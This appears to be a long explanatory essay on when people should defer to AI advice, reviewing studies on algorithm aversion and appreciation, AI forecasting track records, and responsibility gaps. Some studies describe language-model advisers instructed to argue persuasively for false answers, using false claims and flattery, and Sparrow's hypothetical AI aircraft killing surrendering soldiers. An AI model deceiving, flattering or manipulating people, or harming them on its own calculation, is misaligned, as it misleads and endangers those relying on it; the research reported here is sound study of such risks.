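The best-known evidence that people reject better advisers comes from five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which predate today's chatbots and had 2,367 participants in total. Participants predicted either how well past MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw beforehand. Some saw the model's practice forecasts and the correct answers, some made their own forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, which were their own in four studies and someone else's in one.

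The model did better in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to bet on it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of data from the largest study, reports that 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform chose it (57%), compared with 217 of the 508 who had (43%). Seeing their own, larger errors made no detectable difference to people's choices. In that study, participants would have earned an average bonus of 49 cents with the model's forecasts and 30 cents with their own.

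Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better than the human. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller of the two airline studies the difference could have been due to chance.

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it could do so for only 6. Those who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16, which was closer but still far too high. Their mistake was in comparing the model with the alternative, because a model that is worse than expected can still be much better than the alternative. An officer in the benefits office who hears that three flags were wrong and goes back to relying on instinct to pick claims for investigation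 would be making the same mistake if her instinct is worse than the software.

### Trust before seeing any mistakes

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had no information about past performance. This work also predates today's chatbots, and its algorithms mostly just averaged other people's guesses. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

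$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, received the advice 163 pounds, and then guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 153, halfway to the advice, gave it a weight of 0.5. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed the number to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. The averages were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for guesses about romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average these researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

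Another experiment reused the airline task. Before making any estimates, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the model rather than on another participant's estimates, and 66% preferred the model to their own estimates. Logg and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier study, because their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake.

These results show that people are willing to defer, but not that they are good at deciding when to. The advice was the same number under both labels, so the label alone made the difference, much as Oppenheimer's name did for the Yale students. Following the algorithm helped in the first experiment because 163 happened to be nearly right. If the researchers had supplied 190, following it would have made people's guesses worse.

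A follow-up with 671 people is better evidence that people defer too little. The researchers told participants that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people, so participants should have almost entirely replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, but on average they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Logg and colleagues also compared 301 laypeople, recruited online, with 70 US national-security professionals. The professionals gave less weight to advice of any kind, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. But the accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance for an event that then happened.

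Two recent reviews suggest that people do not consistently prefer either AI or humans. Both report differences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with positive numbers favouring AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI ($d = 0.27$) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred humans otherwise ($d = -0.50$). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average of $d = -0.21$ over two decades of experiments on consumers. This preference for humans was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

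Neither average measures how often people make a mistake, because preferring a human is a mistake only when the human is less accurate than the AI. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* summarises a 2021 study in which people imagined having a tumour and chose between surgery and waiting. They changed their judgement more after advice from a human expert than after advice from AI. Since the tumour was imaginary, nobody can tell which adviser they should have followed.

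### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski's preemption thesis goes further than the calculation above. Once an authority says B, a person who leaned towards A should set aside her reasons for A. Lange considers the same rule for AI and calls it AI preemptionism. He traces the main argument for it to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The argument is that if an authority reliably outperforms someone, she will be right most often by adopting its view. If she mixes in her own weaker judgement, she will sometimes overrule the authority, and she will usually be wrong when she does.

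In the worked example, with a 90% adviser, replacing her reasons and weighing them lead to the same answer unless her credence in A was above 0.9, and differ only in how confident she ends up. If she replaces her reasons, she gives the adviser's answer 0.9 every time. If she weighs them, she gives it 0.86 when the adviser disagrees with her and 0.93 when it agrees, which is more accurate. A person who knows how good her own judgement is therefore loses nothing by using it.

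Many people don't know how reliable their own judgement is. Suppose someone feels 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, and her adviser is right 90% of the time. If she answers A and the adviser says B, weighing the adviser's word against her own confidence still leaves her about 68% sure of A, so she will keep her own answer every time they disagree and get 60 questions in 100 right. If she followed the preemption rule and adopted the adviser's answer, she would get 90 right. The track-record argument therefore gives good advice to overconfident people, but it doesn't show that their own reasons stop being evidence.

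Lange raises three objections to preemption, and he thinks all of them are more serious for AI than for human authorities.

One objection is that an authority may have missed something the user knows. Suppose the officer can see that the claimant's two recorded incomes come from a single job that was entered twice when his employer changed payroll companies. The software cannot take this into account. Its accuracy is an average over many claims, and she has reason to think this claim is unlike most of them. Lange warns that people may assume a successful system has already considered whatever they know. The objection succeeds against any rule that tells the officer to ignore the payroll mistake.

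Lange also worries about people who have learned to trust a bad authority. If they set aside their own reasons, they lose the means to discover that it is bad. AI can make this misplaced trust harder to escape because it may also select what people read. This is a real danger, but weighing all the evidence is only a partial remedy. If all of people's evidence comes through the system they trust, weighing it carefully will probably lead them to the same conclusion as deferring would.

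The remaining objection is that people who replace their own reasons with an AI's unexplained verdict understand less than before. A doctor may accept a diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered. This doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be right, so it doesn't matter to a patient who only wants the correct treatment today. But it matters later if the system starts to fail and the doctor no longer has the skill to notice.

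In place of preemption, Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, in which the AI's output counts as one strong reason among the user's others. A user should defer to a system of established reliability unless one of four things is true:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
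- the user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider

This handles the payroll case well, but it is closer to preemption than its name suggests, since a user to whom none of the four exceptions applies defers. The last exception also depends on the user's own judgement, which preemption was supposed to exclude. An overconfident officer could think she had found something the software missed in nearly every file. One way to limit this is to keep a record of her overrides. If she overruled the software fifty times and later checks showed that it was right in forty of those cases, she should overrule it less often.

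### Can an AI system be an authority?

Whether any of this applies to AI depends partly on what an epistemic authority is. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements, and many philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs. Rico Hauswald, whose work Lange draws on, bases authority on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so on his account there can be artificial epistemic authorities. Lange finds this plausible and treats it as a reason to reject the accounts that require belief.

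Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities?*, arguing that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, however accurate their predictions are. In their view, a person who has properly made an AI system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that the obligation to rely on superior knowledge concerns the hybrid, not the system alone. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi also denies that AI systems can be experts or authorities.

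The denial does not affect the calculation, because the formula for credence includes the adviser's accuracy but not its understanding. Nobody thinks that a thermometer understands heat, yet a parent who reads 39.5°C should become more confident that her child has a fever. If nine in ten of the software's flags really were correct, the officer would have good reason to believe a flag, however philosophers classified the software.

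Understanding matters when a case differs from those in the record. A physician who understands why a test works may notice that it won't work on a patient with a rare blood condition, while a system that has only learned a pattern may give its usual answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine therefore give a reason to be careful about relying on a system's record in new kinds of cases, but not a reason to ignore the record where it applies. Their hybrid also depends on the human using her own understanding, which an officer who signs every flagged letter does not do.

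*Facing AI*, a conference abstract, adds the political objection that deference to AI could harm democratic deliberation and invite the misuse of power. This is a reason to be careful about giving a system the power to decide, but the officer could believe a flag and still think a person should make the decision. The abstract also objects that laypeople have no reliable way to tell which AI to trust. This is Goldman's novice problem again, and a good enough track record would help with it.

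### What record would justify deference

Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet the conditions for justified deference. He thinks some medical imaging tools come close, because developers have tested them in clinics for one narrow task and doctors can question odd results. For other systems, developers often publish scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A high score is some evidence of ability, but the answers may have been in the model's training data, and the questions may be unlike the user's.

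Forecasting tournaments avoid the first problem. Entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such tournaments, points out that a model can't have seen answers that do not exist yet. In February 2026, it reported that professional human forecasters were still ahead of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on the institute's own continually updated set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

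This is better evidence for deference than an exam score. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting company, says that its customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. How much this evidence should persuade anyone else depends on details that a headline about a winner leaves out.

An AI forecaster's tournament rank depends on which entrants it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions, which is below the middle. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent AI tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author works with an AI forecasting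 company and thinks AI is now close to the best humans.

The percentage of correct answers can mislead as well. In an earlier Metaculus tournament for bots, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No", so a program that always answered "No" would have been right 80% of the time. For this reason, forecasters prefer measures such as the Brier score. In the version that Logg and colleagues used, a forecast of probability $p$ scores $2(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the tournament's yes-or-no questions, a program that answered "20%" every time would average 0.32 without using any information about the individual questions. A forecaster deserves deference only if it does clearly better than that, and better than the person considering deferring to it.

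Some track records look impressive partly because people mostly hear about the successful ones. Hindustan Times mentions a developer of one forecasting system who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. He may well be very good, but many people bet on such markets and reporters write about the ones who get rich, so his return is weaker evidence of skill than the same return from someone chosen in advance.

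An AI's record is also specific to one system and one kind of task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems that win tournaments. It also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how a certain party's election win would change the likelihood of a stock market crash. Officials often need answers to conditional questions before they choose a policy. A minister who knows that an AI won the Metaculus Cup therefore has good reason to listen to its forecast of whether a bill will pass, but less reason to believe its forecast of the bill's effects.

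People can sometimes build the track record they need by checking a sample of an adviser's answers. Suppose someone wants to know whether an adviser is right 60% or 90% of the time on her kind of question, and she can check 20 answers. If she trusts it only when at least 16 are right, a 60% adviser will pass about 5% of the time and a 90% adviser will fail about 4% of the time. Telling 90% from 95% would take hundreds of answers. She should pick the 20 at random, because people often check the answers that already looked odd.

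The benefits agency could do this for the officer by investigating a random sample of flagged claims, along with some unflagged ones to see how much fraud the software misses, and reporting the results separately for people with salaries and people with irregular earnings. The officer could then defer to the record completely. If it matched the invented figures from earlier, she would give each flag a credence of about 0.27, which is high enough to justify asking an investigator to look at the file but far too low to justify stopping someone's rent money.

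## Whether reliance on AI follows its accuracy

People who trust AI because it seems expert would keep following an articulate adviser that is often wrong, while people who judge advice sensibly would stop once they had a fair chance to notice its errors. Everyday use rarely shows which of these predictions is right, because systems that sound better often are better. Researchers can test them in an experiment by giving people an articulate adviser and deciding in advance how often it will be right.

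### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size, and the options were day 9 (correct) and day 5. Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser that argued for one of the options, and answered each question again afterwards. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. Participants in these conversations knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

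The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants came over to its side:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Participants learned the correct answers | Adviser right 4 times in 4 | Right 2 in 4 | Right 0 in 4 |
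|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they had right and were sure of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they had right and were sure of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied more on the adviser with the better record, while the rest relied on good and bad advisers about equally. The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students might have explained this contrast, but it remained in the third, where the researchers assigned feedback at random. Without feedback, students relied more on the always-wrong adviser, 48% to 38%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance and doesn't show that people prefer bad advice.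 Four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce students' reliance on an adviser when nobody pointed out the errors.

Even with feedback, reliance changed less than accuracy did. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the option it argues against. An adviser that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of students sided with the adviser that was always wrong and 80% with the one that was right half the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, since these were the questions they had been least sure of.

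Some of this was reasonable, because four conversations are not much evidence. Suppose a student expects the adviser to be right nine times in ten, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, nine of them correct. After four straight mistakes, she has in effect seen 9 correct answers out of 14, so she should expect it to be right about 64% of the time. If she gives her own answer a 60% chance, the adviser's is still slightly more likely to be right, and one more mistake would make the two equally likely. The students behaved roughly like this. In the always-wrong group, they chose the adviser's answer in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, so trust started fairly high and fell with feedback. The share rose in the fifth, probably because students were less sure of their own answers.

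The 67% in the third experiment also needs careful interpretation. Students had answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of the students with a reliable adviser therefore gave up a right answer that they had been almost certain of. They had some reason to do so, because two of their four earlier conversations were about questions they had answered confidently and wrongly. About 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The adviser had been right four times and the student only twice, so a student who switched was following the better record. She ended up wrong because the researchers had decided that the adviser's next answer would be false. The benefits officer would be in the same position if an update broke the fraud software overnight.

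The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes from psychology students at one US university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. The researchers chose questions that such students get right about half the time, so the students had little knowledge to check the advice against. People would probably catch more mistakes about their own job or street. The researchers also instructed the adviser to argue for its assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer without such instructions may defend it less skilfully, and few commercial chatbots would be wrong four times out of four.

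These features probably make the percentages higher than they would be in ordinary use. They matter less for the comparison between students with and without feedback, because both groups faced the same kinds of questions and arguments.

### Noticing bad advice without help

Reliance could follow accuracy without any feedback if false claims were harder to argue for, and sometimes they were. In participants' first conversations, before the adviser had any record, the language models won 82% of disagreements when they argued for the truth and 60% when they argued for a falsehood. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that this advantage was worth about 1 percentage point with someone 50% confident in her own answer and about 17 points with someone 90% confident. It came mostly from people who were confident and right. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't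 know, where this advantage is smallest.

Noticing the adviser's mistakes did not make students warier of it either. In the second experiment, students sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of their early disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%, so they were resisting some of the false claims. Afterwards they also reported that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. Yet in the fifth conversation, they followed it just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was bad. The officer might similarly overrule three flags because she knows the claimants, then sign the fourth letter without becoming any warier of the system.

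Students who rated themselves as experienced in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The adviser also succeeded more often when it opened with flattery, which has no bearing on whether it was right. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered much less than GPT-4.5.

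In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025), 300 people judged answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model, and physicians had graded the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They preferred the accurate AI answers to the doctors' answers, but they also rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and said they would be about as willing to act on them. The participants weren't ill themselves, so the study measures only what they said they would do.

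Stakes might make people more careful. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid participants according to how well their investments turned out. Each investor put a fixed sum into an imaginary index fund in each of six periods and had to choose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who pays in $x$ units per period ends up with

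$$(x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{final fee}) \times \text{market growth}$$

and market growth is the same for both. For an investor who pays in 45 units, the provider with the low purchase fee gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 before growth, and its rival gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. The low purchase fee is better for her whether the market rises or falls. For someone who pays in 100 units, the order is reversed, at 89.2 against 91.2. So every investor had a plainly worse option, though it took some arithmetic to see which one it was.

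Researchers instructed a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which provider to promote to investors. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. This rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers instead asked the chatbot to identify the better provider in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from its instructions rather than from errors in calculation.

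Good advice added about 24 percentage points and bad advice took away about 29, which gives little sign that investors were better at resisting the bad advice. From these numbers one can work out how accurate the chatbot must be before it helps. If it promotes the better provider with probability $p$ and is as persuasive as it was in the experiment, the share of good choices is

$$0.872\,p + 0.344\,(1 - p)$$

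This exceeds 0.637 only if $p$ is above about 0.55. A chatbot that was right 52% of the time would leave investors worse off than having no chatbot, because they would follow it too often when it was wrong.

Greubel and colleagues also warned some investors that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investors' choice. The chatbot was just as influential, with 90.0% choosing the better provider when it promoted that one and 35.2% when it promoted the worse one. The warning left out which choice would earn the bonus, so investors could not tell which way to correct for it. They could still have responded by checking the fees themselves, but if many did, their choices did not visibly change.

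### AI advisers and human advisers

The same experiment included human advisers, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the provider they had to promote. The better provider was chosen by 80.1% of investors when the adviser promoted it and by 48.8% when the adviser promoted the worse one. Lay advisers influenced investors less than the chatbot did, so their good advice helped less and their bad advice did less harm. By the calculation above, they would have to be right only about 48% of the time to be worth having. People who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than lay advisers, but still less than the chatbot.

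Jones and colleagues found a similar gap in their fourth experiment, with adults recruited online. Each person's adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and either might have to argue for a false answer. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was one, so AI's reputation may have made it more persuasive.

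The AI also argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. Human advisers defending a true answer supported it with false claims 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People who preferred GPT-5 to such an adviser were responding partly to a real difference in quality.

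All the participants in this experiment learned the correct answers, and the AI's record influenced them more than the human advisers' records did. In the last conversation, 90% sided with an AI that had been right four times and 55% with one that had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who had to defend a correct answer often explained it so badly that they got little credit for being right. On this evidence, reliance on AI can follow a track record more closely than reliance on other people does, if people see the record.

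The human advisers were also worse than the AI at defending falsehoods. In the last conversation, they succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The experiment was too small to show that the gap between true and false answers differs between humans and the AI. If it does, a listener who never gets feedback is less able to tell right answers from wrong ones when the adviser is an AI, because it argues for wrong answers nearly as persuasively as for right ones.

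### When only the name or the style changes

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, compared AI and human advice given without supporting arguments. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles written by people, by an early language model, or partly by each. They estimated the percentage of each article written by a person, saw a single number from either ChatGPT or another student, and could then revise their estimate. An estimate scored 1 minus its distance from the true proportion, so answering 50% for an article that was 70% human-written scored 0.80.

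ChatGPT's estimates scored 0.721 on average and other students' estimates scored 0.719. Yet students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates 0.33, where 0.5 means moving halfway to the advice. The difference in accuracy was far too small to justify this difference in weight, and students learned their results only at the end. The weight they gave ChatGPT was still close to the best choice. Their own first estimates scored about 0.71, and when two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, it is best to move halfway. Students therefore erred more by giving each other's estimates too little weight than by giving ChatGPT's too much.

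Students gave somewhat more weight to advice that was closer to the truth, so they must have got some idea of which numbers were plausible from reading the article themselves. But the weight they gave to advice did not change noticeably over the 30 rounds, which is consistent with the results for the American students who got no feedback.

Fu and Hanaki added linguists as advisers in 2025. They expected students to rely on ChatGPT more than on experts, partly because of the study by Shekar and colleagues, but students in these sessions gave the linguists' numbers a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's 0.51. The linguists' numbers scored only 0.69, though the scores are only loosely comparable because the 11 linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. The students who relied on the linguists did not know their score, and could reasonably expect a linguist to recognise machine-written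 text.

In a survey for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone got health advice from a licensed nurse, from ChatGPT, or from an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data. People found the human nurse's advice more credible than advice from either AI, including the one called a nurse. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than less sceptical people did, although they had no more information about the accuracy of either.

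How surprising the advice was mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. In a scenario about chest discomfort, one version of the advice was to seek emergency care and another was to treat acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. The reflux advice was accurate too, but people found surprising advice less credible, especially when the risk was high. Caution about chest pain is sensible, but people who judge advice by how well it fits their beliefs will have trouble learning from it that those beliefs are wrong.

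Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the source label on the advice separately from its writing style. They prepared each piece of advice in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a certified financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning stayed the same. The 285 participants saw correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

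Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on eight of ten measures, including overall quality and willingness to rely on the advice. Correct labels added little to these differences. Wrong labels had some effect. Labelling the AI-style text as an expert's raised its ratings for quality and for suiting the person's situation by about half a standard deviation each, compared with no label.

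Some of the preference for the planner's style is reasonable, because readers found it clearer, and clear advice is easier to act on. But the substance was the same in every version, so the higher trust did not reflect better advice. Landrum and colleagues and Kapadia and colleagues both collected opinions about advice to fictional people, and neither measured whether anyone acted on it.

Participants gave more credit to a nurse, to linguists and to text that read like a planner's. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever is labelled "AI", but they are consistent with the broader view that people trust signs of expertise, which include a licence and a professional manner.

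### Mistakes that people see

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a list of correct answers, but they do sometimes see an adviser make a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a semester with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed that one of the chosen courses was invalid. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book, found it by asking an AI assistant to check, or was alerted by an AI that automatically monitored the conversation. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

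Participants who saw the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again, even though the schedule they received was correct. That was reasonable, since an adviser who misses one invalid course may miss another. Participants should also have trusted the AI more for catching the mistake, since that is evidence of competence, but they did not.

The study spread 157 people over six versions, so it may have missed a small increase. The AI never made a mistake in any version, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether people would penalise it as they penalised the adviser. The lack of credit resembles a result from Jones and colleagues, who found no clear rise in reliance from the first conversation to the last, even when the adviser was always right. When trust starts high, further successes can't add much to it.

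The result also gives human advisers a reason to run the checks where clients can't see them. If clients rate an adviser lower for a mistake that the software caught in front of them, the adviser will look better by running the software before the meeting. The clients would get the same correct schedule but lose one of their few chances to learn how often the adviser is wrong.

### Where feedback comes late or never

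In these experiments, people's reliance on AI followed its accuracy best when they learned the right answer within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt, and then faced a similar question. Some ordinary uses of AI are like this. A programmer can run code a chatbot wrote, and a traveller who asks for directions to the station soon learns whether they were right. People who know a subject well can also catch some mistakes without feedback.

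For many other kinds of advice, people don't find out until much later whether it was good. Jones and colleagues give money, diet and careers as examples. A pension plan may take thirty years to prove good or bad, and by then the model that recommended it will no longer be in use. Other outcomes have too many causes to show whether the advice was good. An applicant who follows a chatbot's advice on a cover letter and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the letter was bad or another candidate was better. Questions about history, politics and personal relationships may never have an answer that everyone accepts. Jones and colleagues tested only immediate, authoritative feedback and no feedback, so their experiments can't show how much people learn from feedback that is slow, partial or disputed.

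People sometimes see the outcome but still can't judge the advice. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the investor who paid in 45 units and chose the worse provider ended up with about 3% less than she could have had. In a rising market she would still have made a profit, and unless she worked out what she would have earned with the other provider, she would have no reason to think the chatbot had misled her.

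Feedback can also be selective, which may mislead people more than having none. The benefits officer hears about a wrong flag only if the claimant appeals. Suppose one in ten of the 490 honest people flagged in the invented example appeals and wins, and the rest give up and pay. She then hears about 49 mistakes in 670 flags. If she takes silence as confirmation, she will conclude that about 93% of the flags are right, when only about 27% are.

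## The view that automated decisions can leave no one to blame

Suppose the officer, who believes about 93% of the flags are right, stops an honest man's payments. She doesn't know this flag is wrong. The developers never saw his file, and the manager who wrote the office rule has never heard of him. Some philosophers think a case like this can leave a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame for the harm. They need to claim only that the harm could still happen if everyone took proper care, not that people in real offices always do.

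### Control and knowledge

The argument for a gap depends on two of the conditions for blame, that the person could have acted otherwise (control) and could have foreseen the result (knowledge). A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial lacks knowledge. Both caused an injury, and neither deserves blame for it. (Ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have found out, and critics of the gap make much of this.)

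Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the maker and the user of a learning machine can both fail to meet either condition. With an ordinary machine, the maker specifies in the instruction manual how it will behave, and a user who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. This division of responsibility works only if somebody can predict what the machine will do.

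In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover with a signal delay of 20 minutes and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. A second rover steers itself, choosing its route from stored images of the ground it has crossed and records of how difficult each stretch was. If this rover falls into a hole, the technician can say he gave no command, and the programmer can say the method was sound and the rover chose its route from what it had recorded on Mars.

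How much control the programmer loses depends on the kind of program. People can read the rules in a rule-based system and correct a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, so people have to test it to work out what it has learned. Some systems also continue to learn by trial and error while in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Matthias imagines an elevator of this type that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that overall waiting times will approach the best possible, but still be unable to predict how long one passenger will wait.

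Matthias argues that having a person supervise the machine cannot always solve this problem, because nobody can do this properly when the machine has information that its operator lacks, or when it controls too much too quickly, like a program running 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples from rural areas that have no senior pathologist. A pathologist could check its diagnoses, but a clinic with a pathologist wouldn't need the program.

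The cancer program is a weak example of lost control. Its designers deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, so a false alarm results from a choice they can explain and defend. The elevator is a harder case because its maker could know that a few passengers would have long waits, but not which ones. Matthias thinks such statistics do not answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't prevent the next error. But people often deserve blame for harms they could foresee only in general terms, as when someone who speeds past a school every morning hits a child. Matthias's argument is therefore most convincing when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of error the machine made.

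It also applies better to some software than to others. If the benefits agency's program follows fixed rules, somebody could have read the rule that produced the flag. If the program learned from past records and then stopped learning, nobody may be able to read the reason for a flag, but the agency can still measure how often its flags are wrong.

### War crimes and the wish to punish

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. It attacks for a reason rather than through a malfunction, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

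The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as commanders do when they fire artillery that may miss. Sparrow thinks the artillery comparison works for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He also argues that people can't hold the machine itself responsible unless they can punish it, and they can't punish it unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to pity.

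Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. A child makes enough of his own decisions that his commander doesn't fully control him, but doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects these weapons to remain in this middle position for the foreseeable future. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon whose normal use leaves nobody responsible, because he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for the people it kills. An army could make the commander answer for everything the weapon does, but it would then sometimes punish officers for acts they could not control.

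The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply, since most people would blame the adult who armed the child. If Sparrow is right that using such weapons is wrong, a commander who knowingly uses one deserves blame for that decision, even if the bombing was not his crime.

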